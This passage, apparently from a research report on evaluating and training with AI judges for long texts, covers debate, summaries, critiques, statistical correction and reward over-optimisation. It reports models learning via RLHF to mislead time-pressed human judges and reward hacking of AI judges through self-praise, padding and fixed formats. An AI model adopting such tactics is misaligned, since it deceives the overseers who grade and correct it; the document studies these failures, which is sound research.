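Two of the three arrangements described earlier keep people involved. In one, people read AI summaries and decide based on them, and in the other, the AI judge rates everything and people check a sample.

### Judging a book summary without reading the book

OpenAI ran the first large trial with AI summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. The training required people to compare summaries, and they would normally have to read each novel first. GPT-3 could not read a whole novel at once either, because its context window held only 2,048 tokens.

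They turned the job into a tree of small tasks:

1. Software cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens.
2. The model summarises each passage, with summaries of earlier passages in its prompt.
3. Software joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining.

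Trained labellers worked on one task at a time. They saw the input and chose the better of two outputs from the model. At the bottom of the tree the input was a passage from the book. Higher up it was a set of AI summaries, so a labeller could compare two summaries of a large part of a novel without having read any of it. The comparisons were then used to train a reward model and the summariser, much as in InstructGPT.

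| Task | Labeller's time |
|---|---|
| Read one 600-token passage | 2.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of it | 1.5 minutes more |
| Write a summary of it | 4 minutes more |
| A typical set of three comparisons, including reading | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Read a whole book | over 12 hours |
| Write a summary of the book | over 1 hour more |

Summarising a whole book by hand takes over fifty times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that the labour spent on 100,000 of these small tasks would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

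But the factor of fifty compares a whole book with one small task. Comparing two summaries of each of the 200 passages would take a person 13 hours, about as long as reading the book. People save time by checking only some of the tasks and trusting the model with the rest.

This kind of checking does scale well with length. Each round of summarising shortens the text five- to tenfold, so doubling a book's length adds less than one level to the tree. A person who checked every step between the final summary and one passage would have four tasks to do, taking an hour at most.

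### The check by people who had read the books

To evaluate the finished models, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book in full and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a typical human-written summary scored about 6. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, so most were clearly worse than a typical human-written one. But the largest models trained on labellers' comparisons beat those trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Comparisons from labellers who had mostly not read the books had therefore improved the summaries, as judged by people who had read them.

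That is indirect evidence that AI summaries are a good enough basis for a verdict. The two people who had read a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, but the trial has no figure for how often a labeller working from AI summaries would have agreed with them.

Another result suggests that most of the benefit came from the judgements made closest to the text. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the single summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on tasks from the entire tree. The last version of the largest full-tree model was also worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggest poor input as a possible cause, since labellers agreed with each other less when the AI summaries they worked from were incoherent.

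### Errors that pass up the tree

Labellers judged each summary only against its input, so they did not penalise a summary for repeating a mistake from the level below. Ratings of whole-book summaries were much lower than ratings of any single step. If each of four steps kept 90% of the important points, the final summary would contain only 66% of them.

Some mistakes came from summarising a passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A labeller working from the summaries would have no reason to doubt this, because proposals are common in the novel.

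Summaries can also leave out details that become important only later. The clue that identifies the murderer in chapter thirty of a mystery may look trivial in chapter three and be missing from that chapter's summary. Small signs of growing love or resentment can disappear too, because each is too minor for a chapter summary even when together they form a main theme of the book. A human judge would need these details to decide whether the ending was believable.

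The models also confused characters. Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* follows a family after a car crash that kills a girl called Finn, who watches over them as a ghost. In one summary, the crash killed her friend Mo, who later appeared at a wedding. Readers of the book gave this summary 2 out of 7. Someone who had not read the book could have spotted the contradiction but would not have known which part was wrong.

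Other errors don't contradict anything else in the summary, so judges who read only the summary may miss them. One summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in it, probably because the model knew the earlier books. Non-fiction was easier for the model, and all six non-fiction books in the test were among the eleven with the highest-rated model summaries.

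A current model can read a whole novel at once, which should prevent mistakes like the marriage proposal. Omissions are harder to rule out, even with an automatic check such as *BooookScore*. Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to consult the original text whenever the summaries confused them, but GPT-3's short context window and the extra complexity prevented this. Both problems are much smaller today.

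### What written critiques add

AI can also give evaluators critiques of a text instead of a summary. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results of OpenAI's experiment in which critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in short summaries. The source passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, and labellers only had to read as much of them as they needed.

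Labellers took slightly longer with the critiques because they had more flaws to write down. The critiques raised the share of model-written summaries in which labellers found something to criticise from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average score from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers with AI help gave more criticisms of each summary, so Saunders and colleagues checked whether they were accepting bad ones. People who had written deliberately misleading summaries judged which criticisms of their own summaries were valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from labellers with AI help and 73% of those from labellers without it. Labellers gave 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with AI help and 0.62 without it.

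If critiques improve people's verdicts but don't save them time, a comparison for a novel would still take about 13 hours. Critiques would shorten it only if people read less of the book, for example just the pages that each criticism concerns, and they would then miss any flaw that no critique mentioned. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at classifying a summary as flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw, and larger models did not clearly narrow this gap. It therefore makes sense to ask the AI for an overall score as well, and to read the text when the score is low but no criticism is convincing.

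### Debates about a text the judge has not read

A person who works from one AI summary of a text has little means of checking it. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, assuming that, against an able opponent, a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models on science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked each quotation as genuine or unverified. The judges could not see the story. After three rounds, they had a transcript of at most 900 words.

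Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with only the question. People who can read the story get at least 89% of such questions right. At 260 words a minute, the story takes about 20 minutes to read and the debate transcript three and a half, so the judges avoided more than four-fifths of the reading with little loss of accuracy.

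People's confidence also helped identify which of their judgements were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements in which people were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and people had got 94% of those right. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and pay someone to read the story for the others.

Judges became more accurate when both AI debaters argued more persuasively, but less accurate when a lone AI adviser did. Relying on one AI's notes may carry a similar risk, although a summariser, unlike the adviser, is not usually told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also stress that debate needs verified quotations, since a debater could otherwise invent a different plot. They leave open whether debate would work with much larger bodies of evidence.

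AI judges need debates less because they can read quickly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave AI judges similar questions and found that most did better with a debate than with one adviser. But every judge, including the weakest, did best with the article. On questions with no hidden text, a debate helped weak judges little or not at all compared with answering directly.

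Two later experiments had people judge factual claims without a long text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people, mostly on claims about unfamiliar science and technology, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after people saw the AI's arguments. For Khan and colleagues' experiment, the "before" figure is the share when people saw only the question.

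| Experiment | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate helped in all three, but by much less when the judges had no verified quotations from a hidden text. Carro and colleagues chose their participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and 58% is still not far above guessing. Rahman and colleagues' results show that one confident account can easily mislead. Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when a single adviser argued against it.

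Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. Confidence-weighted votes after a debate raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, while discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

A debate also gives judges more rhetoric to resist. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people name the culprit in detective stories they had not read, after a debate between two AI models. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or repeated early impressions. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The debaters were told to keep to the facts of the story, so checking quotations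 would not have removed the effect. The study used only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary AI prose may sway people less.

A full debate may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems, a single independent critique gave AI judges most of the benefit of a debate. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. With a novel, the judge would check those claims by looking up the pages the critic cites.

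All the questions in these experiments have right answers. No judge had to decide which of two long texts was better, a task where both sides could quote accurately and the judge would still have to decide how much each quotation mattered.

### A dispute about misleading answers

Evaluators who cannot check a text may also reward whatever sounds convincing, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn to mislead them. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer programming problems and questions about stories from the collection that Khan and colleagues used. People with limited time judged the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but it did not make the answers correct more often.

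Researchers who had planned to build on this work re-ran part of the code and published an objection. They found that the training software cut each story to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the passage it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. In their own copy of the original set-up, the model eventually gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

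They then gave both models the full story, switched to a model with a longer context window and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. They concluded that much of the reported effect probably came from the faulty set-up. However, they repeated only one of the experiments and used no human judges. They accept that training on people's approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

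The first author, Jiaxin Wen, replied that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that smaller companies may not be able to avoid this. He said the story was deliberately left out of the reward model's prompt because people with little time cannot check a long text either, and he compared this to the hidden stories in the debate experiments. The critics pointed out that the judges in those experiments had other help, including verified quotations and an opponent's arguments.

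With long documents, it is realistic to hide the text from the judge, because a person who judges a novel from notes is in the same position, but not from the model that answers, because context windows can now hold most novels. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. A judge who sees only an argument can still be misled, because nothing in the argument shows whether it is true to the book.

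### Correcting an AI judge with a sample

When the AI judge reads everything, people can measure its bias on a random sample and subtract it. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often model A's novels beat model B's. An AI judge compares 2,000 pairs and prefers A's novel in 60% of them. People then read another 100 pairs, chosen at random from the same source, and the AI judge compares those as well. On these 100 pairs, the AI judge prefers A's novel 63 times and the people prefer it 57 times, so the people are 6 points lower. The method adds this difference to the AI judge's overall result:

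estimate = AI average + average of (human − AI) on the sample = 60% − 6% = 54%

The human verdicts alone would have given 57%. The estimate is lower because the AI judge chose A's novel more often in the sample (63%) than in the other 2,000 pairs (60%), which suggests that the sample happened to favour A.

The error of the estimate has two parts:

error² = V_AI / 2,000 + V_diff / 100

V_AI is the variance of the AI verdicts, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. V_diff is the variance of the differences between human and AI verdicts, and depends on how often they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, with the AI judge alone preferring A in 13 and the people alone preferring A in 7. Each disagreement counts as −1 or +1, so V_diff = 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. Then

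error² = 0.24/2,000 + 0.196/100 = 0.0021

The typical error is the square root of the variance, 4.6 percentage points. The 95% range runs from about 45% to 63%, so the developer still can't tell which model is better.

The 100 human verdicts alone would have had an error of 5.0 points, and adding the AI comparisons reduces it only slightly. At the prices used earlier, the human comparisons cost $26,000 and the AI comparisons about $6,300. Increasing the number of AI comparisons from 2,000 to 20,000 would lower the error only to 4.4 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the human sample.

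The weighted combination described earlier does better, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the AI verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

estimate = λ × AI average + average of (human − λ × AI) on the sample

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the AI judge. For any fixed λ the judge's bias cancels out, so the developer can choose the λ that gives the smallest error. In the example, the best λ is about 0.58, which changes the estimate to 55%.

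The next table assumes that the AI judge's true rate is 60% and the people's is 54%, with the same 2,000 and 100 pairs. The last column shows how many human comparisons would give the same precision without the AI.

| How often AI and people agree | Error with λ = 1 | Best λ | Error with best λ | Equivalent human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 5.7 points | 0.34 | 4.7 points | 113 |
| 80% | 4.6 points | 0.58 | 4.0 points | 152 |
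| 90% | 3.3 points | 0.78 | 3.1 points | 259 |

The lowest of these rates is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers 68.3% of the time. At that rate, giving the AI verdicts full weight is worse than ignoring them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a judge whose kappa with people is at least about 0.6, which makes the human sample as informative as one about one and a half times its size. In the table, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.59.

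Disagreement among people limits what even a perfect judge can add. For two evenly matched models and unlimited AI verdicts, the best weight multiplies the value of each human verdict by

1 / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

where a is how often the AI judge and a single person agree. With raters like Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, a can reach only about 84%, which makes 100 human verdicts worth about 185. An ordinary Goodreads reader, by the earlier estimate, agrees with the average reader's order on only 57% of pairs of novels. A judge that always knew the average reader's preference would then make 100 verdicts worth only 102.

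For novels of similar quality, most of the error comes from differences in taste between readers, and no AI judge can remove it. The method is more useful when readers agree more, for instance when one model's drafts have obvious faults or the question is narrower than which book is better.

The correction also depends on how the developer runs the sample. If people read only the shorter novels because those cost less to evaluate, they measure the judge's bias only on short novels. They also need to read the full texts. If they work from AI summaries, the correction moves the result towards what readers of summaries think, and the estimate doesn't account for anything the summaries left out.

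A developer may want to have people judge the pairs where the AI judge is least certain, but the simple formula assumes a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a person

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but not individual verdicts. A publisher deciding on one manuscript needs to know whether the AI judge's verdict on a single text is as good as a person's. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues addresses this question, and it requires at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items.

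The procedure works like this for three readers and 100 pairs of novels:

1. Leave out reader 1. For each pair, count how many of the other two readers agree with reader 1, and how many agree with the AI.
2. Work out how often the AI does at least as well as reader 1, and how often reader 1 does at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from reader 1's figure, because human verdicts cost more.
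4. Test whether the AI's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat with readers 2 and 3, and adjust for having run three tests.

The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the readers.

Suppose reader 1 does better than the AI on 14 pairs, the AI does better on 10, and they tie on 76. The AI then does at least as well as reader 1 on 86% of pairs, and reader 1 does at least as well as the AI on 90%. With an allowance of 15 points, the AI has to beat 75% (90% minus 15), which it does. If the AI were really 15 points worse, the probability of such a result would be about 1.4%. If the results for the other two readers are similar, the AI passes, even though it was slightly worse than the person it would replace. Because the outcome depends so much on the allowance, a developer should choose it before seeing the results.

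Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and earlier on ten collections of human ratings. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several answers did not help as much.

For novels, the 300 human comparisons in the example would cost $78,000, three times the break-even budget for an AI judge with a five-point bias. The test also requires the same three people to read all 200 books, which would take each of them about 1,300 hours. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected did not meet its requirements.

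Their own test allows the raters to differ from item to item. It replaces one rating in each panel of three with the AI's and repeats this on many random draws of the items. The AI passes if agreement falls by no more than the permitted amount in at least 95% of the draws.

The permitted loss in agreement is a tenth of the disagreement among people. Agreement among trained readers of literary excerpts was roughly 0.41, which leaves a disagreement of 0.59. At that level, the mixed panel's agreement may fall by 0.06, to 0.35. If people's agreement is 0.90, the mixed panel's may fall only to 0.89.

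An AI judge can pass either test and still favour one developer's novels, because both tests measure agreement on individual items and not which developer's novels benefit from the errors. Anyone using the judge to compare two models would still need the sample and the correction.

An AI can also pass the test for a whole pool of readers while disagreeing with a smaller group within it. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group. For fiction, that would mean at least one test with trained readers and one with general readers, since the two groups can prefer opposite texts.

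## AI ratings as a training signal

A sample of human judgments can correct an AI judge's average score only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the sample as on the other texts. Training breaks this condition because the model changes its writing in response to the judge's scores, so the judge soon has to rate texts unlike the ones people checked.

### Why training asks more of a judge

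Suppose an AI judge overrates stories that end with a dream, and one story in a hundred ends that way. In an evaluation, the flaw affects 1% of the texts and barely changes the result. In training, those stories score highest, so the model learns to write more of them. After enough rounds, most of its stories end with a dream, and the judge overrates most of what it writes.

A judge that overrates every story by the same amount does no such harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper about training models against written criteria, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant and cannot make them rise while real quality falls. The damage comes from biases that favour some of the texts a model can write over others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a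 sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

In over-optimisation, only the bias term rises.

### AI feedback against human feedback

Constitutional AI used AI feedback for harmlessness and human feedback for helpfulness, so it could not show which kind works better on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study published at a conference in 2024, compared them on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, and it labelled each pair of outputs as follows:

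1. The judge reads the instructions, the post and two summaries, and writes out its reasoning.
2. Software adds this reasoning to the prompt and asks for the better summary, "1" or "2".
3. The software records the probability the judge gives each answer, such as 60% and 40%.
4. It repeats the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the results, which reduces position bias.

The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then used each to train the smallest version of PaLM 2. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning. Three people ranked each set of outputs without ties.

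| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beats baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback beats baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 52% |

For the third task, people marked each reply as harmless or harmful. They marked 88% of replies from the model trained with AI feedback as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

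Part of the gain came from length, since people tend to prefer longer summaries. The trained models' summaries averaged over 160 characters and the baseline's 132. When Lee and colleagues estimated win rates for summaries of equal length, the model trained on AI feedback beat the baseline 59% of the time and the one trained on human feedback 61%. Length accounted for more than half of each model's lead, and human feedback was no less prone to this effect than AI feedback.

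The AI labels matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favors the AI, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident.

A reward model's agreement with people was also a poor guide to how well it works for training. On held-out human choices between summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels matched people's choices 74% of the time and the one trained on human labels 79%, yet people liked the resulting summarisers equally. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for the AI judge. The simpler prompt led to a more accurate reward model (78% against 74%), but people preferred the summariser trained with the more detailed prompt 59% of the time. A developer therefore has to train a model with each judge and have people compare the results to know which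 judge is better for training.

An AI label cost about 6 cents, which covered two readings of an 830-token prompt at GPT-4's 2023 prices. A human label cost 67 cents, which covered 304 words at about 11 cents per 50 words. At that rate, one human comparison of two 100,000-word novels would cost about $440, more than the $260 estimated from reading time.

### Scoring outputs directly

In a second method, direct scoring, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the judge rate every new output from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so equal probability on 7 and 8 gave 7.5. They then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1.

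People preferred the directly scored summariser to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the summariser trained through a reward model using the same small judge. When people compared the two summarisers, they preferred the directly scored one 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from outputs the summariser wrote before training and becomes less reliable as the summariser's writing changes.

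When a model was trained to give helpful replies, its starting version rated the replies, and the trained model still beat the baseline 66% of the time. So a model can learn from its own ratings, at least for short replies.

Direct scoring takes more compute than using a reward model for long documents, because the judge has to read every draft the model writes during training. With a reward model, the judge is needed only once, to label the pairs the reward model learns from.

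All of these texts were short enough for a rater to read a post and several summaries in a few minutes. The posts had at most 1,024 tokens and the summaries at most 128 (under a hundred words). The experiment shows that AI feedback can match human feedback on texts that people can easily read in full. It did not test whether feedback from a model that sometimes makes mistakes about a long plot would train another model to write good novels.

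### Where the gains come from

When AI feedback improves a model, the improvement may come from how the developer trained the model beforehand. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) studied a two-stage training process common among open-source developers. The model first imitated answers written by a teacher model, usually GPT-3.5, then learned from a critic, usually the stronger GPT-4, which chose the better of two answers.

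Sharma and colleagues tested what happened when GPT-4 also wrote the answers. They used the same prompts for each method and had GPT-4 judge the finished models on 805 instructions.

- Learning from GPT-4's choices after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most models.
- Simply imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model.
- After a model had imitated GPT-4, learning from GPT-4's choices added little or nothing.

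The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model gave the feedback and the final verdicts. Sharma and colleagues got similar results with Claude as the critic. They explain the results with a simplified case of 100 possible answers ranked from worst to best, where the student's answers cluster around the 40th and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback can only reinforce answers the student already gives, so it moves the student part of the way up. Imitating the teacher takes the student straight to the teacher's level.

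They say AI feedback could still help a student model that sometimes writes better answers than its teacher, and they warn against applying the result to human feedback. No people judged the finished models.

Sharma and colleagues also note that using a language model to compare two answers may cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both. For novels, comparing is cheaper at current prices: it costs about $3 to compare two and about $7 to write one.

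### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

The simplest way to improve writing with a judge's scores is best-of-n sampling, which means writing n drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. The calculations below are original illustrations, not published results.

Suppose the judge's scores and the drafts' true quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line on average, with correlation r. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of that draft, also in standard deviations above the mean, is

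expected quality = 2.5 × r

A judge's tau can be converted to a correlation with the formula r = sin(π × tau / 2). NovelCritique's tau of 0.277 with readers' ratings of novels corresponds to r = 0.42. At that correlation, the chosen draft is on average about 1.05 standard deviations better than a typical one. A draft at that level is better than about 85% of the others.

| Judge | r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
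|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English novels (tau 0.152) | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| NovelCritique, English novels (tau 0.277) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5, Chinese novels (tau 0.456) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| A perfect judge | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Even an imperfect judge is useful here. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary Goodreads reader's rating correlates at about 0.23 with the average rating. Having such a reader read all 100 drafts would cost $12,800, and the reader would pick one only 0.57 standard deviations above the mean. These correlations come from published books, though, and drafts of one story by one model may be harder to tell apart.

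The judge's score overstates the improvement. With NovelCritique, the winning draft's score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality is only 1.05 above. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises the winning score by 1.70 standard deviations and the quality by 0.71. A developer who looked only at the scores would overestimate the progress more as the number of drafts grew, even though the judge has no particular bias.

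Now suppose the judge also likes length. It adds half a point for every standard deviation of extra length, and length has nothing to do with quality. The spread of the scores grows to √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12, and the search splits its effort between quality and length:

quality gain = 0.42 × 2.5 / 1.12 = 0.94

length gain = 0.5 × 2.5 / 1.12 = 1.12

The table shows the effect on the chosen draft if drafts average 90,000 words with a standard deviation of 15,000.

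| Weight on length | Quality gain | Length gain | Average length of chosen draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 90,000 words |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 107,000 words |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.77 | 117,000 words |

A judge's preference for length does little harm to quality in best-of-n, which can only choose among drafts the model already writes. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, starting each round from the longer drafts of the round before, so the extra length eventually lowers quality. Suppose a draft that is L standard deviations longer than ideal loses 0.1L² in quality, and the judge adds 0.5L to its score for the length. Even if the judge also deducts the full loss in quality, the score changes by 0.5L − 0.1L². This is highest at L = 2.5, where the score has risen by 0.625 and quality has fallen by 0.625.

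### Over-optimisation in experiments

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of the outputs throughout training, and people are too slow to rate them at every step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against those, and tracked the gold model's score. Past a certain point, more optimisation lowered it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

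gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d grows as the optimisation moves the outputs away from their starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and falls to zero at d = α / β. Reinforcement learning moved the outputs further for the same improvement, but the relation between the two scores was similar. Larger language models wrote better from the start and gained less from the optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount.

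Cheap AI labels let a developer train the reward model on far more comparisons, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which also used a large reward model as the standard, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the gain followed the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, it would be only about 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 600.

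Wang and colleagues studied the effect of a judge's biases by adding them on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an AI judge that scored answers against written criteria. A second AI judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or stalled.

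The table shows the runs on instruction-following tasks where this happened. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training. The test score comes from a separate benchmark, on which the untrained model scored 31.7.

| Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Training step at which exploitation began | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
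| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The model discovered a feature sooner when that feature was already more common in good answers, since training then reinforced both together. This makes length a likely target, because longer answers are often better at first. After training with any of the three biased judges, the model was worse than before.

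A benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers can miss the damage. On one such benchmark, Arena-Hard, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model (10.3) and well above the model trained without a bonus (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it had learned also raised its scores from the benchmark's judge.

Over-optimisation also occurs without planted biases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. They then measured how often all three panel members marked a criterion as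 unmet when the judge had marked it as newly met by the trained model.

| Judge in training | Medicine, start → end | Science, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

On a separate set of medical questions, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge was best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the judge's scores never indicated that training should stop. The model trained with the better judge was still improving at the end. A gap of about 10 to 16 points in the judges' agreement rates might not matter much in an evaluation, but here it led to about a sevenfold difference in wrongly credited criteria.

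### When the criteria leave something out

Training with the better judge still produced a worse model by one measure. When the three models on the panel were given the criteria, they chose the trained model's answer on 86% of the medical questions. Without the criteria, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78%. They rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

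Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the criteria were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be padded or subtly wrong. Training therefore made the answers longer and increased the number of false claims in them. The study is correlational on this point, and no people compared the answers.

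A rubric for novels may have the same weakness. A judge can check that a novel has a subplot, a distinctive setting and a change in the main character, but a model can learn to supply all three in a book that readers don't want to finish. Judges made a similar mistake outside training when they gave high scores to long answers that covered everything except the hard part.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for gaps in the criteria and repairs them before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop training by comparing the probability the model assigns to its answers with and without the criteria in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns the criteria, and in their runs it stopped shrinking within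 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. This check needs no panel, which would be a large saving for long documents.

### Why a panel keeps the biases its members share

*RubricArmor* lists combining several reward models as a common remedy for over-optimisation. Like a jury of judges, it helps only if the models' errors differ. Take five judges that each have a correlation of 0.42 with true quality. The correlation of their average score is

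r × √(m / (1 + (m − 1) × c))

where m is the number of judges and c is the correlation between two judges' scores. If the judges share nothing except their sensitivity to quality, c is 0.42² = 0.18, and the panel's correlation is 0.72. The best of 100 drafts is then 1.8 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.05. If the judges are similar and c is 0.6, the panel reaches only 0.51, and no number of such judges can take it past 0.54.

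If all five judges add half a point per standard deviation of length and their other errors are independent, averaging their scores raises the chosen draft's quality gain from 0.94 to 1.37 and its length gain from 1.12 to 1.63. Both gains grow by the same proportion because averaging reduces the independent errors, so the choice depends more on both quality and the shared length bias.

Several results suggest that AI judges share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type. Their weak judge made far more errors than their strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, followed by accepting any text on the right topic. The panel's shift in preference from the trained model to the untrained one is another example, since three models from different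 companies all followed the same incomplete criteria.

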